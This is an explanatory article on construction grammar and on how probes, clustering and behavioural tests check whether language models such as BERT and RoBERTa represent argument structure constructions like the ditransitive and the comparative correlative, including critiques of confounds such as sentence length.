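# Grammatical constructions in language-model representations, and how probes test for them

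## What a construction is and what a probe measures

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories, dating from the 1980s, which hold that a speaker's knowledge of a language consists of learned pairings of form and meaning, called constructions. A language model learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Nobody programs grammatical rules into it, yet the better models produce fluent sentences, and since 2020 researchers have asked whether these models learn to represent constructions. They usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a linguistic label from the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. Linguists disagree about whether constructions exist in the sense this work assumes, and a high probe score supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

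### Pairings of form and meaning

A construction can be any size. In *Constructions*, the linguist Adele Goldberg (2003) lists word parts such as *pre-* and *-ing*, whole words, idioms, and sentence patterns with no fixed words. The idiom *give the devil his due* is one of the more concrete constructions because all its words are fixed, and a learner has to memorise the meaning of the whole phrase.

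The comparative correlative is a more abstract construction. It has the form "the X-er, the Y-er", as in "The more you think about it, the less you understand". Only *the* and the comparative forms are constant, and speakers fill in the rest. Some of its grammar does not follow from the general rules of English. *The* normally opens a noun phrase, but here it requires a comparative, and the two halves stand side by side without a conjunction. The pattern itself also conveys that the second half varies with the first.

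The ditransitive has no fixed words. It consists of a subject, a verb and two objects ("He baked her a muffin"), and it expresses actual or intended transfer. Goldberg shows this by comparing paraphrases. "Liza bought a book for Zach" can mean that Liza did the shopping because Zach was busy, but "Liza bought Zach a book" can only mean that Liza intended Zach to have it. One can send a book to storage, but "Liza sent storage a book" sounds wrong because the ditransitive requires a recipient capable of receiving something. The verbs *buy* and *send* don't impose this requirement themselves.

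Goldberg (1998), in *Patterns of Experience in Patterns of Language*, defines a construction as a pairing of form and function in which some aspect of either is not strictly predictable from the component parts. By 2003 many constructionists also counted fully predictable patterns, as long as speakers use them often enough to store them in memory. The wider definition admits many more constructions and makes it harder to decide what counts as one, including when a pattern is found in a language model.

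Much of the probing work concerns argument structure constructions, which are clause patterns with a meaning of their own. Goldberg's list includes these four:

| Construction | Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, two objects | X causes Y to receive Z | Pat faxed Bill the letter. |
| Caused-motion | subject, verb, object, phrase of place or direction | X causes Y to move Z | Pat sneezed the foam off the cappuccino. |
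| Resultative | subject, verb, object, phrase naming a result | X causes Y to become Z | She kissed him unconscious. |
| Intransitive motion | subject, verb, phrase of place or direction | X moves Y | The fly buzzed into the room. |

The best-known example used to argue that clause patterns carry meaning is often worded "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", and Goldberg credits it to Kathleen Ahrens. *Sneeze* is normally an intransitive verb with one participant, the person who sneezes. This sentence has three (a person, some foam, and a place that the foam leaves), and it entails that the sneeze moved the foam. If the main verb determines a sentence's form and meaning, *sneeze* needs an additional sense here, roughly "cause something to move by sneezing", another for "She sneezed her nose red", and yet another for "She sneezed her way to the emergency room". Goldberg instead keeps the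 verb's ordinary sense and attributes the causing and the moving to the clause pattern, with the sneeze as the means.

Goldberg (1998), in *The Relationships Between Verbs and Constructions*, argues that if "cause to move by sneezing" were a natural verb meaning, some language should have a separate stem for it, but we don't find such stems. She also argues that a child learning *kick* from "Pat kicked Chris the ball" need not conclude that the verb means giving, because the clause pattern directs attention to a scene of transfer and the verb names a salient action within that scene.

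### Rival accounts of the same sentences

Goldberg's case leans on the judgement that the extra verb senses are implausible, and lexicalists, who keep argument structure in the verb, reply that their theory never needed those senses. Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, give each verb an entry that lists its arguments. The entry for *nibble* lists two noun phrases and links them to the nibbler and the thing nibbled. Lexical rules then derive new items from the listed ones, and one such rule turns two-argument *bake* into a three-argument *bake* with a recipient. The derived item need not sit in the mental dictionary as a separate sense. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball" the rule yields

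cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y)),

that is, x's kicking of y causes z to receive y. A constructionist arrives at the same composite meaning. On this point Müller and Wechsler are persuasive: the kicking and sneezing sentences show that the extra meaning comes from somewhere other than the basic verb, but not whether a clause pattern or a rule on verbs supplies it.

Müller and Wechsler's positive evidence comes from verbs joined by *and*. Speakers can normally join two verbs this way only if both take the same number and type of complements. Müller and Wechsler cite a writer's phrase, "offered and made me a wonderful espresso". *Offer* inherently takes a recipient, so *made* must have acquired one before the pair combined with its objects, as a lexical rule (a rule that applies to words) predicts. A reviewer pointed out that a construction could attach to the verb just as early. They agree,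 but answer that such a construction would be a lexical rule under another name. They also accept some phrasal constructions as meaningful patterns, such as "student after student" and "Off with his head!" In *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, Goldberg (2019) grants that a newer lexicalist device, an invisible template that combines with a root verb, solves several problems of the older rules, but maintains that it still has problems of its own.

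Generative grammarians, who work in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, go further and treat constructions as by-products of more general rules. *Government–binding/principles and parameters theory* (Lasnik and Lohndal, 2010) describes how the theory of the 1980s explained apparently complex patterns through the interaction of simple modules. In "The rabbit was killed by John", *the rabbit* starts out as the object of the verb, then moves to the front and leaves a silent trace. This kind of movement is general, so the grammar needs no separate unit for the passive. A verb's entry in the lexicon specifies what the verb requires; *solve* needs an object and *sleep* does not.

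In *Generative Grammar and the Faculty of Language*, Chomsky, Gallego and Ott reduce the machinery of grammar to a lexicon and one basic operation, MERGE, which takes two items and forms a set of them. When one item is already inside the other, the result is displacement, as in the passive. To turn "The tall man who is from Italy is happy" into a question, English speakers front the structurally highest *is*, not the first one in the string. Chomsky and colleagues hold that all languages prefer structure to linear order in this way, although linear rules would be easier to compute. They object that accounts of grammar as statistical learning from use leave this central fact unexplained.

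Goldberg replies that learners must pick up odd constructions such as "the X-er, the Y-er" from what they hear, as linguists agree. Regular patterns are more frequent, so they should be easier to learn the same way. She attributes what languages have in common to general constraints on processing and learning. Her reply makes a strong case that constructions can be learned, but it explains less well why languages avoid rules that count words.

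A probe cannot settle this dispute. Lexicalists and constructionists both expect *bake* to behave differently in "bake a cake" and "bake Chris a cake", and generative linguists have no reason to doubt that ditransitive sentences share regularities a statistical learner could detect. A classifier that picks out ditransitives confirms only that they have something in common, which no side denies.

### From a sentence to a score

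The models in this literature are mostly small or old by 2026 standards: BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019) and Pythia-1.4B (2023). All three are transformers, which process a sentence in the same general way. The model splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. At this point *baked* has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mix of information from other words to each word's vector, and a further step transforms the result. After a few layers, the vector for *baked* also reflects the words around it.

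Every word has one vector per layer, which researchers call a representation or embedding. The base version of BERT has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector. In BERT and RoBERTa, a word's vector can reflect the whole sentence, while in Pythia it reflects only that word and the ones before it.

Sentences differ in length, but a classifier needs an input of constant size. The common solution is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the words. For example, if a model used only two numbers per word and gave "Pat baked Chris a cake" the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2), (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the sentence would be represented by their average, (2, 1). Averaging discards word order, except for any information about it that the layers have already encoded in the individual vectors.

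A linear probe takes the pooled vector h and computes the probability that the sentence carries a label, such as "ditransitive":

P(label | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weight vector w has as many numbers as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant b is added to this sum, and the logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. During training, researchers adjust only w and b, not the language model, until the formula assigns high probabilities to the correct labels in a training set. They score the probe on a separate test set because a probe with hundreds of weights can memorise the sentences it was trained on. They keep the probe linear because a more powerful classifier might work out the category from simpler information in h, and its success would then reveal little about how the model had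 organised that information.

Suppose training ends with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the test set contains two ditransitives and four caused-motion sentences. The vectors are invented.

| Test sentence | True label | h | w·h + b | P(ditransitive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat baked Chris a cake. | ditransitive | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Liza bought Zach a book. | ditransitive | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
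| Pat sent a package to the boarder. | caused-motion | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Pat sliced the carrots into the salad. | caused-motion | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Pat sneezed the foam off the cappuccino. | caused-motion | (0.5, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Pat put the ball on the table. | caused-motion | (0, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe gets every sentence right except the one with *sent*. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here five out of six, or 0.83. That figure means little without a baseline, which is the score one could get without the knowledge being tested. Random guessing between two labels gives 0.5 on average, and always answering "caused-motion" gives 0.67 on this set.

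The F-score guards against lopsided sets. It combines precision, the share of sentences labelled ditransitive by the probe that really are (two of three), with recall, the share of real ditransitives that the probe finds (two of two):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8.

If ten sentences in a hundred were ditransitive, a classifier that never gave that label would have an accuracy of 0.9 but an F-score of 0.

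A high score on unseen sentences shows that the label can be read off the vectors linearly, meaning that a flat boundary in the space of representations separates one kind of sentence from the other. It does not show which properties of the sentences make this possible. Both ditransitives in the table have five words and all four caused-motion sentences have seven, so a rule that counted words would score six out of six and beat the probe. Every caused-motion sentence also contains a preposition. Length and prepositions are confounds, properties that go along with the label and let a classifier succeed without detecting the construction. Some researchers add a control task, in which the same probe learns arbitrary labels attached to words, to see how much it achieves by memorising vocabulary.

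Another safeguard is to test the probe on material from a different source. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits a probe for grammaticality on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tests it on all 67 datasets of BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs (sentence pairs that differ only in the property under test). It reports accuracy and how often the probe gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Comparing sentences within a pair holds most of their other properties constant.

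Even a probe free of confounds doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A vector may encode a distinction that the model doesn't use to predict the next word. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, therefore separate probing, which decodes linguistic features from a model's internal states, from causal intervention, in which researchers change those states and observe the effect on the output. They consider the causal studies especially promising.

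### How researchers have tested for constructions

Researchers usually start with a construction that a linguist has defined. They collect examples from a corpus or write their own, then add distractors, which are sentences that resemble the construction but are not examples of it. For the comparative correlative, a distractor might be "The older brother envied the younger one", which contains *the* plus a comparative twice. The researchers label each sentence, and the probe's score is how often its predictions match the labels. Because the labels depend on the linguist's judgement, the procedure cannot show that a category was badly drawn.

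*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (Weissweiler et al., 2023) surveys the early work and explains why existing methods fit constructions poorly. Minimal pairs suit agreement errors such as "the teacher who met the students are smart", where changing one word corrects the sentence, but many constructions have no counterpart that differs so slightly. Methods that look for links between a head word and its dependents miss patterns such as "thirty miles an hour", which has no head on most constructionist analyses.

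By then, four studies had devised tests specifically for constructions. In 2020 Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences contained the same construction. It reached about 85% accuracy after 500 training examples, though accuracy varied widely between rare and frequent constructions. An algorithm had extracted these constructions from text as recurring patterns, such as "personal pronoun + *didn't* + verb + *how*", and no linguist had checked the list. In 2022 Tseng and colleagues used a list of Mandarin constructions compiled by linguists. They found that two Chinese BERT-based models had more trouble predicting words in open slots than in fixed ones, as one would expect if the models had learned which parts of a pattern can vary. This test used the models' own predictions, so it needed no probe. Also in 2022, Li and colleagues grouped sentences by their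 vectors and compared how well the groups matched the sentences' constructions with how well they matched the verbs.

The remaining study, Weissweiler et al. (2022), is the clearest example of the usual procedure. The researchers searched a corpus for sentences with the general form of the comparative correlative, separated true instances from distractors by hand, and made more pairs by reordering words. A probe on mean-pooled vectors easily separated the two classes. When the researchers tested whether the models could apply the construction's meaning to a new case, none did better than chance.

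The survey found that the results on form agreed with one another, though they were mostly for English, and that there was almost no evidence on meaning, because only one of the four studies had tested it. The survey also warned against combining the results, because each team defined constructional knowledge differently. When researchers choose which constructions to test, well-known examples are certainly constructions but probably have stronger meanings than most, while an automatically compiled list is broader but may include patterns that no speaker treats as a unit. Researchers still study BERT, as in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (February 2026), but scores from models of this size and age do not show what the largest current systems represent.

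Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this kind of evidence. Li and colleagues (2022) argued that language models learn constructions as categories that hold across different words. The comparative correlative results suggest that models learn the form of a construction without its meaning. Dunn and Eida (2025) argue in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* that probing as researchers practise it would also confirm constructions that do not exist.

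## The view that models learn constructions as categories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, set out to show that language models represent a clause pattern separately from the verb in it. They take lexicalists to hold that the main verb determines what a clause means, in which case sentences with the same verb should have similar vectors. If the clause pattern has its own meaning, the vector for "Bob cut Joe the bread" should be similar to those for other ditransitives, even those with different verbs. Psychologists had already tested this question on human readers, and Li and colleagues adapted two of those experiments for language models.

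### Sixteen cards in four piles

In 1970 Healy and Miller asked people to sort sentences by meaning. People put sentences with the same verb together more often than sentences with the same subject, and Healy and Miller concluded that the verb was the main determinant of sentence meaning. Bencini and Goldberg (2000), in *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning*, gave the verb a stronger rival, the clause pattern. They crossed four verbs with four constructions, one of them the plain transitive (X acts on Y), and so obtained sixteen sentences:

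| | throw | get | slice | take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Anita threw the hammer. | Michelle got the book. | Barbara sliced the bread. | Audrey took the watch. |
| Ditransitive | Chris threw Linda the pencil. | Beth got Liz an invitation. | Jennifer sliced Terry an apple. | Paula took Sue a message. |
| Caused-motion | Pat threw the keys onto the roof. | Laura got the ball into the net. | Meg sliced the ham onto the plate. | Kim took the rose into the house. |
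| Resultative | Lyn threw the box apart. | Dana got the mattress inflated. | Nancy sliced the tire open. | Rachel took the wall down. |

Seventeen people sorted sentences on index cards into four piles by overall meaning. Each sentence could be grouped by its verb or by its construction. For example, "Chris threw Linda the pencil" could go with the other *throw* sentences or with "Beth got Liz an invitation", which has the same construction. The task favours sorting by verb, because people tend to sort by one simple dimension and the repeated verb provides one.

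Few people sort the cards purely by verb or purely by construction, so the experimenters counted how many cards would have to change piles to make the sort pure. Suppose someone sorts by construction but puts "Dana got the mattress inflated" with the caused-motion cards. One move turns this into a pure construction sort, while a pure verb sort is eleven moves away. The maximum is twelve moves, because each pile in a pure verb sort holds one card of each construction, so turning it into a construction sort leaves four cards in place and moves the other twelve.

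On average, people's piles were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. In their short 1999 report, *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, Bencini and Goldberg write that 41% of participants sorted entirely by construction and none sorted entirely by verb. They took this as proof that people recognise abstract links between clause patterns and meanings.

The result is less stable than these figures suggest. As Li and colleagues point out, Bencini and Goldberg ran the task twice with slightly different instructions and got significantly different results. Later studies in other languages had mixed results. Sentence length is also a possible cue besides meaning, since every transitive card has four words and every caused-motion card has seven.

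### The sorting task for language models

Before Li and colleagues ran the sorting task on language models, Fowles-Winkler and Michaelis (2005) tried to replicate the result with a hand-built simulation of human cognition, in *An ACT-R Model of Sentence Sorting with Argument Structure Constructions*. A language model is a more interesting test because nobody builds categories into it.

In his doctoral thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) explains why he took test material from psycholinguistics. Standard benchmarks contain accidental regularities that let a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by answering "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains a negation. Linguists who write sentences for human experiments try to remove such shortcuts. But they write very few sentences, and sixteen is too small a sample for firm statistics.

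Li and colleagues therefore generated new sets with the same design. For each set, a program drew four verbs from a pool of ten that fit all four constructions (*cut*, *hit*, *get*, *kick*, *pull*, *punch*, *push*, *slice*, *tear* and *throw*). It then filled in names, objects and complements so that each sentence made sense and sentences with the same construction shared no vocabulary. The vocabulary condition matters most, because without it sentences could be grouped together just for repeating a noun. The program produced 1,000 sets of sixteen sentences.

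The researchers ran each sentence through a model and averaged the word vectors at the second-to-last layer, since the last layer specialises in predicting words. They measured how far apart two sentences u and v were by the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …).

A clustering algorithm started with each sentence in its own group and kept merging the closest groups until four remained, which could differ in size. The algorithm doesn't name its groups, so a matching procedure paired each group with a construction so that the fewest sentences would have to move, and then did the same for verbs. Each set received two scores between 0 and 12, as for people. The experiment trained no classifier and used the labels only for scoring. This is an advantage over a probe, which may learn a category that the model itself does not distinguish.

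The five models were four MiniBERTas, which are versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and RoBERTa-base, which was trained on 30 billion. The 1-million-token model produced groups closer to a sort by verb, while the other four produced groups closer to a sort by construction, increasingly so as the amount of training text grew. All the differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

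Li and colleagues see the same trend in people. In a 2002 study of 110 Chinese speakers of English, beginners sorted sentences mainly by verb, while advanced learners sorted them much as native speakers do. On this account, anyone can notice a repeated verb, but grasping the clause pattern takes experience. Li and colleagues infer that constructions are fairly easy to learn, because ten million tokens is roughly what models need for other grammatical knowledge and less than they need for common sense.

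Li and colleagues also tested a multilingual version of BERT and a single-language model for each of German, Italian and Spanish, using sentence cards from other researchers' sorting experiments. All of these models grouped the sentences more by construction than by verb, which the people who sorted the cards did not always do. Li and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion because they had only one set of sentences per language.

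*Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, a review of this early work, accepts that the grouping of the English sentences must reflect an underlying pattern, since it does not depend on shared words. That seems right, but the pattern need not be meaning. Sentences of one construction also share an order of word classes, and usually a length. The human participants were told to sort by meaning, whereas the clustering algorithm used only the distances between vectors, which reflect everything the vectors encode. Li and colleagues describe sentences with the same construction as more similar in meaning to the model, but this experiment alone does not show that the similarity is one of meaning. The parallel with learners is suggestive, but the two trends could have different causes.

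### Nonsense sentences

The second experiment, by Johnson and Goldberg in 2013, tested meaning directly. People saw nonsense sentences such as "He daxed her the norp", then a string of letters, and had to decide quickly whether the string was an English word. They recognised *gave* faster than *made* after a ditransitive sentence. No word in the sentence means giving, so the pattern itself must have brought the idea of transfer to mind.

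This technique, called priming, is difficult to apply directly to language models. Researchers have imitated it by training the model further on the first sentence, or by joining sentences that would rarely occur together. Li and colleagues measured distances instead. They also replaced the invented words with real ones, since a model may behave erratically on strings that were not in its training data. A program filled four fixed templates with random past-tense verbs, nouns and adjectives from a news corpus, making 5,000 sentences for each construction. Li and colleagues compared each construction with two verbs close to it in meaning, one frequent and one rarer. The verbs came from Johnson and Goldberg, whose set of constructions included a removal construction in place of the transitive.

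| Construction | Nonsense sentence | Frequent verb | Rarer verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | She traded her the epicenter. | gave | handed |
| Resultative | He cut it seasonal. | made | turned |
| Caused-motion | He registered it on the diamond. | put | placed |
| Removal | He declined it from her. | took | removed |

Li and colleagues took the vector for *traded* in "She traded her the epicenter" and measured its distance to the vectors for *gave*, *made*, *put* and *took*. They represented each of these four verbs by the average of its vectors across a 4-million-word sample of the British National Corpus. All the vectors came from the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa-base. If the ditransitive construction passes its meaning to any verb used in it, *traded* should be closer to *gave* than to the other three.

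Across the four constructions, the random verbs were significantly closer to the matching comparison verb than to the other three (p < .001). With frequent comparison verbs, the matching verb was the nearest for every construction. With rarer ones, the average difference remained, but for some constructions the matching verb was only the second nearest. Distances were also larger overall with the rarer verbs, which fits earlier findings that rare words lie at the edge of a model's vector space.

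Li and colleagues discuss three ways in which this result could mislead. One concerns the shape of the vector space. Vectors from such models crowd into a narrow cone and a few of their dimensions take very large values, so those few can dominate any distance (researchers call the crowding anisotropy). The remedy is to rescale each dimension i by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, estimated from a sample of ordinary text:

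zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Both experiments gave nearly the same results after this correction, which disposes of the worry.

Another objection is that fixed words in the templates could identify the construction. The random verbs could not, since each was equally likely to appear in every construction, but *from* occurs only in removal sentences and *on* only in caused-motion ones. Li and colleagues reply that the ditransitive and resultative templates contain no such word, and that the matching verb was still nearest for these constructions. But the templates never vary, so the words next to the verb still identify the construction. For example, only the ditransitive has *him* or *her* straight after the verb.

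Li and colleagues' method assumes that a verb's vector represents its meaning, but such vectors also carry information about neighbouring words and syntax. They cite an estimate that 87% of the uses of *give* are ditransitive, so the averaged vector for *gave* may encode "a verb followed by two noun phrases" as well as "transfer". If so, *traded* in "She traded her the epicenter" would resemble it because of the frame alone. They suggest testing instead whether the model treats the sentence as entailing that someone received something, and leave this to future work.

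Johnson and Goldberg's original experiment also tested verbs such as *transferred*, which is close in meaning to *gave* and *handed* but does not typically occur in the ditransitive, and people recognised these faster too. Li and colleagues dropped this condition because one of its four verbs, *ousted*, was too rare. Without it, their result links each clause pattern to the verbs that usually fill it, but leaves open whether the link depends on meaning or only on the contexts where those verbs typically appear. The difference is important for a theory that defines constructions as pairings of form and meaning.

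### Where in the network the categories appear

Later work looks more closely at where in a network constructions become distinguishable. In *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025) had GPT-4 write 2,000 sentences, 500 for each of the four constructions on Bencini and Goldberg's cards. They followed the opening determiner, subject, verb and object separately through BERT's twelve layers, rather than averaging over the sentence. They also followed the marker that BERT places at the start of every input, whose vector often serves as a summary of the whole sentence.

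They measured grouping with a score called the generalised discrimination value (GDV). After bringing all dimensions to a common scale, it compares distances within a construction with distances between constructions:

GDV = (average distance within constructions − average distance between constructions) / √D,

where D is the number of dimensions, here 768. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and −1 indicates very strong separation. They also trained a linear probe for each layer and position to choose among the four constructions, with chance at 25%.

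The start marker's vectors grouped best in layers 2 to 4, less well in the middle layers and slightly better again towards the end. The verb's vectors separated more with depth. The object's vectors showed no grouping at the input and grouped best in layer 10. The probes did far better than this uneven grouping would suggest, scoring above 90% at every position from layer 2 onwards.

The most striking evidence comes from the opening determiner. Before the first layer, *the* has the same vector in every sentence, so the probe scored 25%. Two layers later, the probe could identify the construction from the vector for *the* more than 90% of the time, so the network had passed information about the rest of the sentence to that position. Most of the probe's errors on the start marker confused resultatives with transitives, which makes linguistic sense because "The artist painted the wall blue"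 is a transitive sentence until its last word.

The information that reached the determiner may not have been about constructions. The sentence templates have five words for the transitive, five for the ditransitive, seven for the resultative and eight for the caused-motion construction. If every sentence followed its template, a rule that counted words and guessed between the transitive and ditransitive would score 75%. Vocabulary also distinguished the constructions. The verb, subject and object probes beat chance even before the first layer, so some words must have occurred more often in one construction than in others. Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge that typical words such as *give* may cue a construction and recommend balancing word frequencies in future studies.

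To test the role of sentence structure, they randomised the structure of the sentences within each construction and report that the grouping became significantly worse. That would be evidence against sentence length alone explaining the grouping, but they give no figures, so readers can't tell how much of the grouping remained. They also write in one place that they fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on their sentences, and in another that they used it without fine-tuning. If they did fine-tune it, the extra training could partly explain the groups.

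In a companion study, *Analysis of argument structure constructions in a deep recurrent language model* (2025), the same three researchers trained an LSTM from scratch to predict the next word in 2,000 sentences of the same four types. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Each word was entered as an arbitrary number, so the network had no prior knowledge of meaning. The constructions formed distinct groups in all layers, most clearly in the last one before the output.

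Ramezani and colleagues conclude that even a simple network can form abstract representations of constructions. But their network was exposed to no English beyond 2,000 uniform sentences, so its groups may reflect the templates rather than anything general about English. The researchers prompted GPT-4 for sentences with the same number of words in each syntactic role, which makes the sentences of one construction very alike. They also padded every sentence with filler to the length of the longest, and this puts the difference in length directly into the input.

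In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu used sentences written by people. They searched the fiction sections of a British and an American corpus and checked the hits by hand, keeping 200 sentences each for the resultative, the caused-motion construction, the ditransitive and the *way* construction. In the *way* construction, as in "He fought his way to the top", someone makes progress by means of the action. They searched only fiction so that differences in style between genres would not be mistaken for differences between constructions, and they used BERT without further training.

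The results resemble those for the GPT-4 sentences. Probe accuracy was near chance in layer 1, above 90% at all positions from layer 2 onwards, and often above 95% for the verb and the start marker. Separation peaked at layer 4, with a GDV of about −0.072. Liu and Wu describe the constructions as maximally separable there, but the score is weak on a scale where −1 means strong separation. Probes can be accurate despite the weak GDV because the GDV averages over all 768 dimensions, while a probe can rely on the few that differ between constructions. Together, the results suggest that the construction is easy to decode from the vector but accounts for only a small part of what the vector encodes.

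Liu and Wu argue that constructions are more than conveniences of analysis if a network that only learned to predict words also groups sentences by construction. They emphasize the *way* construction, whose sentences formed the tightest and most isolated group. But their search looked for a verb followed by a possessive and the word *way*, so every sentence in this group contains that word, and a model needs no subtle knowledge to tell the group apart. The American search for ditransitives likewise required a pronoun directly after the verb, and the one for resultatives required a noun followed by an adjective. The study doesn't control for length or vocabulary, and it has no baseline showing how well these surface cues would separate the constructions without BERT.

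Both BERT studies also examined attention. They added up how much of it a word receives from the rest of the sentence and compared two constructions, 1 and 2, with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

FDR = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ is the average attention received in sentences of one construction and σ² its variance. In both studies the object had the highest ratios, followed by the verb. Liu and Wu infer that BERT tells constructions apart mainly through the relation between verb and object. The measure depends on sentence length, though. Each word hands out attention that sums to one, so a longer sentence has more attention in total and the object's share can rise or fall for that reason alone. Length cannot be the whole story, since the subject showed hardly any difference, but neither study separates the two influences.

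Researchers also run layer-by-layer probes on larger and newer models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tests for parallelism, not grammatical constructions, by probing every layer of three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and a weighted mixture of all layers. These models process text only from left to right, so the probes use the vector of the last word in a passage.

### A comparison with brain recordings

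If people and networks independently arrived at the same categories, that would strengthen the view that constructions are real units of language. Ramezani, Kinfe and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Representations of Linguistic Constructions in Human and Artificial Neural Systems*, looked for such a match with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Native English speakers listened to a synthetic voice read 200 sentences generated by GPT-4, 50 for each of the four constructions. The number of participants is ten in the abstract, twelve in the methods section and eleven in the group results, all small samples.

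A classifier trained on the recordings identified the construction 30% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. On pairs of constructions, where chance is 50%, it reached 70.5% for ditransitives against resultatives and between 62% and 68% for three other pairs. It stayed at chance for caused-motion against resultative and for ditransitive against transitive. The differences appeared mostly around the object and hardly at all at the subject. The researchers repeated the analysis with no verb shared between the training and test sentences. Accuracy fell slightly but the pattern held, so the verbs are unlikely to explain the results.

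Ramezani and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share a similarity structure, meaning that constructions close together in one are also close together in the other. They compared the two only qualitatively, and the match is partial. Transitives and ditransitives lay close together in the LSTM and were indistinguishable in the EEG. But the probe on BERT's start-marker vectors most often confused transitives with resultatives, which the EEG classifier told apart 64% of the time. Ditransitives and resultatives were the easiest pair to tell apart in the EEG, but they overlapped in the BERT layers that separated the constructions best overall.

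The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully control sentence length or vocabulary, and the pattern of successes hints at a simpler cause. The transitive and ditransitive examples end with the object, while the caused-motion and resultative ones continue after it. The classifier could separate all four pairs that combine a type that ends with the object and one that continues, but it could not separate either of the other two pairs. The recordings may therefore differ because speech had ended in some but not in others, and keeping the verbs apart does not rule this out.

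## The view that models learn the form but not the meaning

Construction grammarians claim that a construction pairs a form with a meaning, so a probe that detects only the form does not test whether a model has learned the meaning. The distances that Li and colleagues measured in RoBERTa did not settle this either, because a verb's vector reflects its usual contexts as well as its sense. Other researchers have tested meaning more directly by checking whether a model draws the conclusions that a construction supports. Between 2022 and 2025, small models mostly failed these tests, and GPT-4 failed one of them. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

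### Behavioural tests and probes for meaning

A behavioural test relies on the model's own output. Researchers give the model a text and compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, or they ask it a question and read the answer. They don't train a classifier, so the model must both have the knowledge and apply it.

To probe for meaning, researchers train the usual classifier on a label such as "the adjective causes the event in the clause". Their labelled examples teach the classifier which difference to look for, so the researchers supply part of the answer. The classifier's score is open to the same confounds as the score of a probe for form.

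Probes and behavioural tests can disagree. A model may encode a distinction but fail a behavioural test because a stronger tendency, such as repeating the most recent word, outweighs it. It may also pass the test by using a shortcut. Designing a good test of meaning mostly involves ruling out these two possibilities.

### Applying "the X-er, the Y-er"

In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) tested models on both form and meaning. Their probe for form easily separated comparative correlatives from look-alikes. Their behavioural test of meaning gives the model a rule and then a case to which it applies. An item might read: "The richer you are, the sadder you are. The poorer you are, the happier you are. Anna is richer than Ben. Therefore, Anna is ____ than Ben." The model passes if it gives "sadder" a higher probability than "happier"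 in the blank. The second sentence isn't needed for the answer, but it ensures that the wrong word also appears in the text. Random guessing would score 50%.

The test suits BERT, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa, which all learned to fill blanks during training. Weissweiler and colleagues generated 144,800 sentences from 20 adjectives, their antonyms and 33 names, and checked for three biases:

- Models might repeat the nearest adjective, which in the basic version is the wrong answer. A second version reverses the order of the two rules.
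- Models might favour a word regardless of context. A third version exchanges the two answers, so that the rich are now happier and the poor sadder.
- Models might associate certain names with certain adjectives. A fourth version swaps the names.

| Model | Accuracy, wrong answer nearer the blank | Accuracy, right answer nearer the blank | Items whose outcome changed when the answers were exchanged |
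|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 37% | 67% | 73% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56% | 68% | 79% |
| DeBERTa-base | 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47% | 49% | 82% |

A model that applied the rule would answer correctly both before and after the exchange. DeBERTa-base switched between right and wrong on almost every item, so it chose the same adjective whatever the rule stated. BERT mainly followed word order. Swapping the names changed less than 5% of outcomes.

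To remove these biases, the researchers divided each adjective's probability by its average probability in five texts C₁ to C₅ that lack the necessary information:

P_c(a | text) = P(a | text) / [(P(a | C₁) + … + P(a | C₅)) / 5].

They built these texts by dropping the rules, asking about two new people, or describing the case with an unrelated adjective. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, and they found no evidence of understanding.

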